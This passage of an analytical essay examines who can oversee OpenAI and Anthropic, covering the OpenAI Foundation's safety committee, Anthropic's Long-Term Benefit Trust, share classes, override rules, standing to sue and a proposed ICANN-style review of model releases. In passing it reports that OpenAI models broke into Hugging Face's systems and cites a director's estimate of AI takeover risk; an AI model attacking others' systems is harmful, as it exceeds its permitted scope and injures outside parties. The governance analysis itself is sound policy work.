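This meets Delaware's condition as the state summarised it, but California's memorandum requires "at least one current" director of the nonprofit to serve only there, and Christiano was new. Under a literal reading, an existing director should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. California may well be satisfied anyway, since Christiano knows far more about the committee's subject than most of the directors who might have left. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary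 requires such expertise.

Christiano has been unusually outspoken for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He is free to say so, but he has one of eleven votes at the Foundation and none at the company.

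### What could weaken the agreements

The company's first annual report on its mission was also due around the end of October. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision and when the committee has used its powers. Publishing the committee's contract would answer much of the first question.

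The critics knew of no change to the company's charter by then, and no transaction that required notice to the states. Fried expects pressure for changes if investors object to the structure when OpenAI tries to list its shares. He told Gioino that it "wouldn't surprise" him if the company went back to the attorneys general to have the agreement modified.

OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with California's attorney general unless both parties consent in writing, so the attorney general could refuse. But the public, whose interests the memorandum protects, is not a party to it, and a later attorney general could release OpenAI from its promises without asking anyone else in California.

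## What can Anthropic's trust do, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and most of its influence comes from that power. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it has no right to halt a model's release. The company's seven co-founders gained a majority of the general shareholder vote when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and they can probably overrule the trust if enough employees side with them. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, because it has always been a for-profit company and designed the trust itself.

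### A trust without beneficiaries

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for misusing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows in which the trustees pursue a goal and there are no beneficiaries. Its goal matches the company's legal purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must make sure the company balances that purpose against profit and the interests of those it affects.

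Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created the trust. It was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally weigh the public's interests against profit. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still have a strong incentive to put stockholders first. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder with no financial interest. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no investment value but carries the right to choose directors.

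*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the rules for the trust's five voting trustees. The company picked the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so each regularly needs the others' support to stay on. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, does little except keep the trust under Delaware law.

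The trust's right to choose directors grew in stages, from one of five seats to two and then three. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter, the last stage would begin in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It gave November 2024 as the expected date.

### Slow appointments

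The trust took much longer to appoint a majority of the board than to qualify to do so. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority. Weeks later Jay Kreps, a software executive it had appointed earlier, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The trust's main power is to fill four board seats, and it had left one of them open for about five months while the company prepared to go public.

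The trust has also been slow to fill its own seats. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. The 2024 analysis criticised the trust for not having replaced either of them.

By October 2026, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only one of the first five trustees who remained. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant.

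The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That description fits its members. Anthropic puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four is best known for it. They may be better prepared for a dispute about money or national security than for one about whether a safety test was adequate.

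### What the trustees are told, and what they can do about it

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or when the expense would clearly exceed the benefit. Anthropic has given trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, and has consulted them about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules on dangerous models.

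The trustees also receive advance notice of some transactions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Under the 2024 charter, they got five calendar days' notice of a sale of half or more of the company's voting power, compared with the 21 days' notice that the OpenAI Foundation gives California's attorney general. Five days might be enough for trustees who already had replacement directors in mind, but it would be very little time to find any.

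None of this gives the trustees a say in the decision itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the stock market listing, denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they had chosen. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The release could happen before this process finished, so in practice the trustees would have to rely on the threat of replacement to persuade the directors.

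It is also unclear whether a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit mandate for this. He called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people.

The trust's directors hold some useful positions. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also appears to have chosen, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But the trust's power has also made the board somewhat less independent. Because one holder elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

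### The founders' share

Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve a special share for its co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It filed to list its shares on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

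| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
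| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share lets them decide ordinary shareholder votes and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust's share lets it elect the rest of the board but gives it no vote on general matters. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

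New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity but would keep the same say in how the share's votes are cast. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as Class A's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The trust's share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. From then on, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share to someone with no commitment to the mission. In that case, the charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

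### Three accounts of the override

Sources disagree about how the trust can be changed or ended without its consent. In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to change it. The trustees could amend it with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. As a "failsafe", a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow with the trust's power. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave a figure for the supermajority, but press reports have since put it at 85% of the votes.

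Readings of the charter make the trust look safer. The 2024 analysis found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required both a special majority of stockholders and three-quarters of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four would have to agree. In October 2026 loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust in the charter then in force. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock.

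Most of the disagreement goes away if the override is in the trust agreement rather than the charter. The charter defines what the Class T share can do, while the trust agreement governs the trust that holds the share. Shareholders who cannot abolish the share may therefore still be able to end the trust or change its terms. This was loops's conclusion, but it was a guess because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. It also does not fit perfectly with the lawyers' 2023 account, which described a single set of amendment procedures covering both documents. The charter may have changed since then, or one of the readings may be wrong. The 2024 analysis had already noticed that two of the charter's articles seemed to conflict, with one apparently letting the share exist forever unless the trust gave it up.

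The listing then changed the rules again. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is the best evidence of the current position because the filing is the newest document. It also fits Popular AI's description of the employees' class as voting on specified protections, and Stokel-Walker's account that any change would need substantial agreement from several parties. An override therefore almost certainly exists, but it now depends more on the founders and employees than on outside investors.

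### What 85% would mean

If the founders' share counted towards the total, it would greatly change what an override set at 85% of all votes requires. The founders would start with 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9 from the 49.9 that Class A shareholders hold, or about 70% of the other votes. Lichtenberg counts about 240 million Class A shares for each founder and reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Their own Class A shares would supply at least five of the missing points, and they would need about two-thirds of the remaining votes.

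| Position of the founders | Votes needed to end the trust at an 85% threshold |
|---|---|
| United in favour | About 70% of Class A, including their own |
| United against | Impossible, because everyone else has only 49.9% |
| No majority either way | 85% of Class A |
| Their share has lapsed | 85% of Class A |

These sums would change if the employees' Class E votes also counted, as Mowshowitz's reading implies. But if the founders' share counts, outside investors could not remove the trust while the founders supported it. Amazon and Google could not help them, because Class N shares generally have no vote. Investors did have such an override in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because of it. The listing appears to have transferred that power to the founders, at least while their share lasts.

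### Who can take the trustees to court

If the trustees neglected their purpose, almost nobody could sue them. The trust exists for humanity's benefit, but the public has no standing, because a benefit to everyone does not make anyone a legal beneficiary. Delaware's law on purpose trusts solves this by letting the trust's terms name who may enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but they do not give the size of the stake or the length of time.

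This leaves enforcement to the people the trust is supposed to restrain. Anthropic could sue trustees who pushed it too hard, but it would have little reason to sue trustees who did nothing. A stockholder might, but stockholders are more likely to object to lost profits than to lax oversight. An attorney general can enforce a charitable trust for the public, but Delaware's statute covers noncharitable purposes. So Delaware's attorney general has no obvious way to hold the trustees to account, though the office oversees the OpenAI Foundation. The separate right to sue a public benefit corporation's directors would also give the public little help, because it belongs to stockholders.

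The 2024 analysis raised the concern that this clause might let stockholders control the trust through the courts. An independent person told its author that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. That makes an override by lawsuit less worrying, but it also means the clause cannot make passive trustees act unless their passivity breaks the rules.

### Does the override make trustees careful or powerless?

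Anthropic defends the override as a precaution. It called the trust an experiment and argued that few people get a new structure right on the first attempt, so stockholders needed a way to correct a serious mistake. Without an override, nobody could remove the five trustees, who choose their own successors, even if they damaged the company. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of removal to make trustees more careful. A high threshold also gives trustees room to disagree with investors, because a bare majority of shareholders cannot remove them.

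*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from before the charter analysis, made the opposing case. It mainly complained that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It argued that the trust was meant to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and a high threshold for overruling it may offer the least protection when the stakes are highest. Stockholders might split over a cautious safety policy, but nearly all of them could turn against trustees who held back a model essential to the company's revenue. After reading the charter, the author still had these concerns but was slightly reassured to find nothing worse.

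Both arguments assumed that the investors were the threat. Since the listing, the more important question is what happens if the trustees oppose the founders, who run the company. The override makes the trust weak in such a conflict. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board, and at Anthropic the same coalition could vote as well as threaten to resign. The founders' willingness to give up most of their equity might make them better guardians of the mission than ordinary shareholders. That would be a reason to trust the founders, but it would not make them accountable to anyone else.

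The override also matters less than it seems, because a trust could be defeated even if shareholders had no override. Altman returned to OpenAI without a shareholder vote. The same 2024 post warned that the real distribution of power inside an AI company may not match its documents. Trustees who removed directors over a founder's objection would still need people willing to run the company, regardless of the trust agreement's supermajority rules.

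No public conflict has tested these powers. The trust has not publicly removed a director or opposed a release, and shareholders have not tried to overrule it. Its reports and private conversations may have changed some of Anthropic's decisions, but nobody has published an example of the trust deterring the company. The vacancies are the clearest public evidence of how the trustees work, and they suggest that the trust has so far been too patient for an overseer in a fast-moving industry.

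## Could the devices that worked elsewhere bind the overseers of AI developers?

Some of these devices could bind the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic, but each would need a change that insiders accept or a legislature imposes. Both companies already have overseers with formal powers, but no outsider can make them use those powers in time to matter. The gap is wider at Anthropic, where almost nobody can sue the trustees, than at OpenAI, where two attorneys general can sue the Foundation. A quick independent review of release decisions looks like the most practical addition, provided that people can request it before they are harmed.

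### What each device would need

| Device | What it needs | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Where the change would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | A published text, claimants, time | Public mission rule, unpublished safety contract, no outside claimants | Trust agreement unpublished in October 2026; only the company and large stockholders can enforce it | Contract with the company; trust agreement |
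| Community veto | A defined electorate | None | Employees, on limited matters | Charter |
| Election | Votes that bind the board | Directors choose their successors | Trustees choose theirs | Bylaws; trust agreement |
| State supervision | Legal power, staff, technical knowledge | Two attorneys general with few specialists | No charity supervisor | Statute or signed agreement |
| Exit | Somewhere to go | Rival developers | Rival developers | No document can supply it |

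An ICANN panel can rule against ICANN because everyone can read the bylaws. A panel reviewing the OpenAI Foundation could read California's memorandum, but not the contract that gives the safety committee its veto. Anthropic has published less. In October 2026, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" that apparently includes the trust as a party. Neither this agreement nor the trust agreement was public, and the Voting Agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Without both documents, an outsider cannot tell whether the trustees have broken a duty. Letting an outsider enforce the trustees' duties would not require a new law, however, because the trust agreement names who may enforce it and could add a university or a retired judge.

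A community veto is harder to copy, because both companies' missions name humanity as the beneficiary and nobody can draw up a voters' roll for it. ICANN solved a similar problem by giving votes to five organised constituencies. The nearest equivalent at either AI company is the limited vote that Anthropic's employees get through their Class E stock. Employees know the models well and are easy to count. But if Mowshowitz is right that they and the founders can together overrule the trust, their votes threaten the overseer more than they help it. Many are also partly paid in shares, and a *Harvard Law Review* note cited by Fried and Reiter calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission. Anthropic could amend its charter so that Class E holders could block a weaker safety policy but not help to remove trustees, though their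 shares would still give them a reason not to use that veto.

Wikimedia's trustees showed that an election does little to constrain a board that can refuse the winner. Outsiders do not have even that vote on the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic. A worldwide poll of AI users would attract fake accounts and organised campaigns, so the IETF's random draw is a better model. Anthropic's trust could let a committee, drawn by lot from qualified researchers who own no shares in an AI developer, fill one of its five seats. The trust agreement would have to make the committee's choice binding. The other four trustees could outvote this one, but they would not have chosen that person.

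State supervision applies to OpenAI only because it began as a charity. OpenAI signed its agreement to get its reorganisation approved, and Anthropic, which was never a charity, has little reason to volunteer for a similar one. Supervisors also need technical expertise. Delaware hired a law firm and an investment bank to review the reorganisation, but neither is well suited to judging whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. California can already hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense when the Foundation gives notice of a major change. If California and the Foundation extended that clause to safety decisions, the state could get technical advice without a larger budget.

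The threat of exit would probably make AI developers less cautious. Customers can switch developers quickly, but the people a dangerous model would hurt are mostly not its customers. Customers who leave are more likely to do so because a model refuses their requests than because they think it is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether competition from open Chinese models would lead the two companies to rethink some of their guardrails. Staff can make a stronger threat to leave, and at OpenAI they used it to bring back the chief executive, but no charter clause can make staff or customers threaten to leave for the sake of caution.

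### Reviewing a decision to release a model

Suppose OpenAI has accepted a review process modelled on ICANN's and wants to release a model that its own tests put just below the Critical level for cyberattacks. An outside testing firm has told OpenAI's staff that the model may be above that level, but nobody has passed the report to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee lets the release go ahead, and the testing firm objects.

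The firm would first have to identify a decision to challenge. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee may therefore allow a release by not stopping it. The ICDR rules for ICANN cases cover failures to act as well as actions, and OpenAI's rules would need to do the same. The company would also have to publish notice of each planned release and the committee's position on it, because people cannot challenge a decision they have not heard about.

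Next comes the text for the panel to apply. The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions would be a poor choice, because it concerns what they had in mind. The Preparedness Framework is more specific, but OpenAI can rewrite it and has left gaps in it. A short set of published release rules in the contract between the Foundation and the company would work better. For example:

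- The committee must receive every internal and outside test result that bears on a severe risk.
- It must record the risk level it thinks the model has reached, and explain any disagreement with an outside tester.
- It may not allow the release of a model at a level for which OpenAI has no written safeguards.

A panel could check all of these without deciding whether the model is safe. In the example, OpenAI has clearly broken the first.

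ICANN's standing rule, which requires direct harm, would defeat the claim. Hugging Face could have shown direct harm after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, but hardly anyone can show it before a release, when a review would do the most good. The panel in Namecheap's case accepted a present risk as harm, but a company that buys domain names is much easier to identify than the future victim of a cyberattack. OpenAI's rules would therefore have to name some claimants who need not prove harm, as ICANN's do for the Empowered Community. Reasonable candidates are the two attorneys general, any director of the Foundation, and any outside tester who examined the model.

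Competitors should not be on the list. The .web dispute showed how much a rival can gain from delay, and ICDR's rules limit a competitor's access to commercially sensitive documents, so a rival would have to argue without seeing some of the evidence. A competitor could still submit a brief as an *amicus curiae*, a participant who offers arguments without being a party. ICDR's rules allow this for people who have a material interest in a case but no standing to bring it.

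ICANN's review panels judge a case afresh unless it concerns the board's fiduciary duties. Under the same rule, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that every release decision is an exercise of fiduciary duty and so exempt from fresh review. The release rules should instead have the panel defer only to how the committee weighed the risks once it had a complete record, and decide for itself whether the record was complete. Here it was not, so the firm should win on that point.

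The firm would also need emergency relief, because the model might be on sale before the panel rules. It would pass two of the three parts of ICANN's test. First, a later ruling could not repair the harm, since OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot undo a break-in. Second, the missing report raises serious questions about the decision. The third part requires the balance of hardships to tip decidedly towards "the party seeking relief". OpenAI would lose weeks of sales and the testing firm would lose nothing, so on a literal reading the firm fails this part. For it to pass, the rules would have to count hardship to the public as well. In urgent cases an ICDR panelist can grant relief before hearing the other side, but must then consider its objections as soon as reasonably possible.

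An automatic standstill would be simpler than arguing about relief each time. OpenAI would wait ten days after its notice before releasing the model. A claim from anyone on the list would extend the wait until the panel ruled, up to 30 days.

ICANN's remedy would also be too weak, because it lets the board take its time, as it did over .web. This panel would need the power to annul a decision without making a new one, as the IAB can with the IESG's decisions. The model would stay off the market until the committee had decided again on a full record. For the ruling to bind OpenAI, both the Foundation and the company would have to sign the contract and agree that a court could enforce it.

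The panel might annul the approval on day 30. The committee would then read the report and, ten days later, allow the release but limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers. On the five-outcome scale this is a reopening, and it would have produced a restriction and some written reasons. If the committee had read the report at the start, explained why it disagreed and allowed the release, the firm would probably have lost. So the procedure can't make overseers cautious, though it can make them decide on full information.

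### Can a review keep up?

| Step | ICANN | Release review |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 120 days from learning of the effect | 10 days from the notice |
| Ruling | Target of six months; 11 to 34 months in practice | Day 30 |
| Appeal | Within 60 days, to the full standing panel | None before the new decision |
| New decision by the insiders | Days to about two years | Whenever the committee is ready, with the model on hold |

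ICANN's filing period alone is longer than the time between some AI model releases. OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and had considered and shelved a successor by the end of that month. If a ruling took as long as the first one on .web, a developer that released a major model every two months would release about fifteen more while waiting for it.

Thirty days would be faster than any formal case described so far. The fastest was Elz's appeal over IPv6 addresses, which concerned a few pages of text and took the IAB six weeks to decide. To move faster, OpenAI would need a panel in place before the first dispute, with technical staff and security clearance. ICANN took eight years to appoint its standing panel. The review would also have to be limited to models above a stated level of capability, or the panel would have to consider every minor update.

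### Who can sue today

Without a special process, the main way to challenge in court how either company balances profit and purpose is through Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce that balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need to own only the lesser of 2% of its shares or $2 million worth. Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no such minimum for stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation.

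Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake that stockholders need in order to sue. A Reuters report carried by KSL put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, the old threshold of 2% would be $30 billion, while the new threshold of $2 million is one part in 750,000 of the company. A pension fund could easily qualify, and a group of determined activists might, because stockholders can pool their shares. They would have to plan ahead, because in a suit on the company's behalf Delaware generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. OpenAI is not listed, so its threshold is still 2%. The Foundation's 26% stake exceeds this, but the Foundation would have little need to sue directors it can dismiss.

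The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect the balance, probably falls below the threshold because its single share has no economic rights. On a plain reading of the statute, it therefore cannot sue to enforce the balance and has to rely on its power over directors.

A stockholder who got into court would still face a test that is very forgiving to directors. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety reports and released the model anyway would almost certainly pass. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Damages are also unlikely because, unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict do not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by getting the balance wrong, and Delaware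 lets companies exempt directors from damages for lesser faults. The realistic remedy is a court order that blocks or corrects a decision.

People outside the company have no claim under this law. Directors must consider the interests of anyone the company's product might injure, but under the statute they owe that person no duty on account of those interests. An injured person would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

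A Delaware judge recently gave directors of public benefit corporations more freedom to favour the mission. Under the *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price. On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that a court could not apply that rule to a public benefit corporation, because its directors have to weigh other interests as well, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that he left open whether a modified form of heightened scrutiny might still apply.

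The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could now refuse such a bid with much less fear of losing in court. But the ruling does not oblige them to refuse, and Delaware law also protects, within wide limits, directors who do not put the public first.

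### What reformers want

Several current proposals would produce more information. loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, arguing that the public should know who governs a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity. Publication would settle most of the argument over who can override the trust, and it would be little burden to the company. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure them and how well it has met them. Anthropic could also use the statute's option of having its charter require that the report be public and follow an outside body's standard. That would address the concern of some of the experts who told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society.

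Embedded evaluators, testers from other organisations who work inside a developer and can examine its models before release, would give outsiders a closer view. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept them on its own, but he thinks it will take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does the same. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation that would require the leading developers to have embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training.

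Evaluators would supply much of the technical knowledge that state officials lack, but a developer that invites them voluntarily can ask them to leave. They would be more useful with a right to report directly to an attorney general, or to file a claim like the testing firm's. Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would leave time for a 30-day review. It would also cover models still inside the company, like those that attacked Hugging Face, which a review limited to releases would have missed.

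Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would give more people the right to sue. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), based on a 2024 lecture, he argues that companies should at first bear strict liability when their AI harms others, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A company could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own system. If the entity responsible could not pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to one that could, and in the last resort to individual investors. Over time, courts might allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decision-making.

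Strine's plan would help the people Delaware's corporate law leaves out, and they would not need to own shares. But it would apply only after someone had been hurt, and a catastrophe could be too large for any developer or group of investors to pay for. More narrowly, Delaware could let its attorney general enforce the balancing duty at the largest AI developers. The test would still favour directors, but the attorney general could bring a case for the public.

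### Secrets, delay and friendly reviewers

Developers would rightly object that a panel cannot examine a model's dangerous abilities in public without teaching them to attackers, so ICANN's practice of publishing its panels' reasoning would need some adjustment. ICDR's rules already let a panel protect trade secrets and personal data when it shares documents with additional claimants, and Wikipedia's arbitrators reviewed Fram's ban on redacted evidence. A small panel with clearance could similarly review protected evidence and publish a ruling without the technical details. The public would have to trust some of the panel's reasoning, but at present people often do not know that the committee has considered a model at all. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

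OpenAI got through two pauses of up to two weeks in 2026, which weakens the objection about delay. A month's delay would matter more if rivals did not have to wait too, or if the new model fixed a dangerous flaw in the old one. The rules could exempt urgent fixes, but only a law could make rivals wait.

Capture of the reviewers is harder to prevent. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those have worked for a developer or would like to. Reviewers who depend on a company for access or fees may also learn not to upset it. Protections used elsewhere include ICANN's fixed terms for panelists and the irrevocable trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board. Money should not be an obstacle, since Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, which would be worth about $75 billion at the expected valuation, to a "public benefit" fund. The choice of reviewers matters more.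 Meta picked its board's first co-chairs, and an AI developer should not do the same. The attorneys general could approve a pool of candidates, and a lottery could assign them to cases.

Big companies can also capture the rules themselves by asking for requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Limiting the requirements to the few developers with the most capable models would partly answer that complaint, but those developers could still lobby over the details.

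### Is this a job for government alone?

Strine thinks society should not trust the developers of a new technology to restrain themselves, and cites tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol. He compares competition without strict rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Because companies can play countries off against one another, he also wants the United States, the EU and other rich democracies to act together.

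Fried and Reiter reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, so they advise regulators not to rely on voluntary ones. But they also accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and they think overseers inside the companies could have benefits.

The case for regulation is convincing on coverage, because a review process that OpenAI had signed would not apply to a competitor that had refused to sign. It is less convincing as a reason to give up on private devices. Regulators can also be captured, and they would need the same things as a private panel: clear rules, complete records, people who understand the models, and a decision within weeks.

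Under California's agreement with OpenAI, a committee inside the organisation holds a veto, and the state can sue if the Foundation lets the contract behind that veto lapse. A legislature could require every large developer to have such a committee, publish its powers and name outsiders who may challenge its decisions. Magnum was able to rewrite the rules for Ben & Jerry's directors because those rules were in the company's own bylaws. If the rules for AI overseers were in a statute, insiders would have to persuade a legislature to change them.
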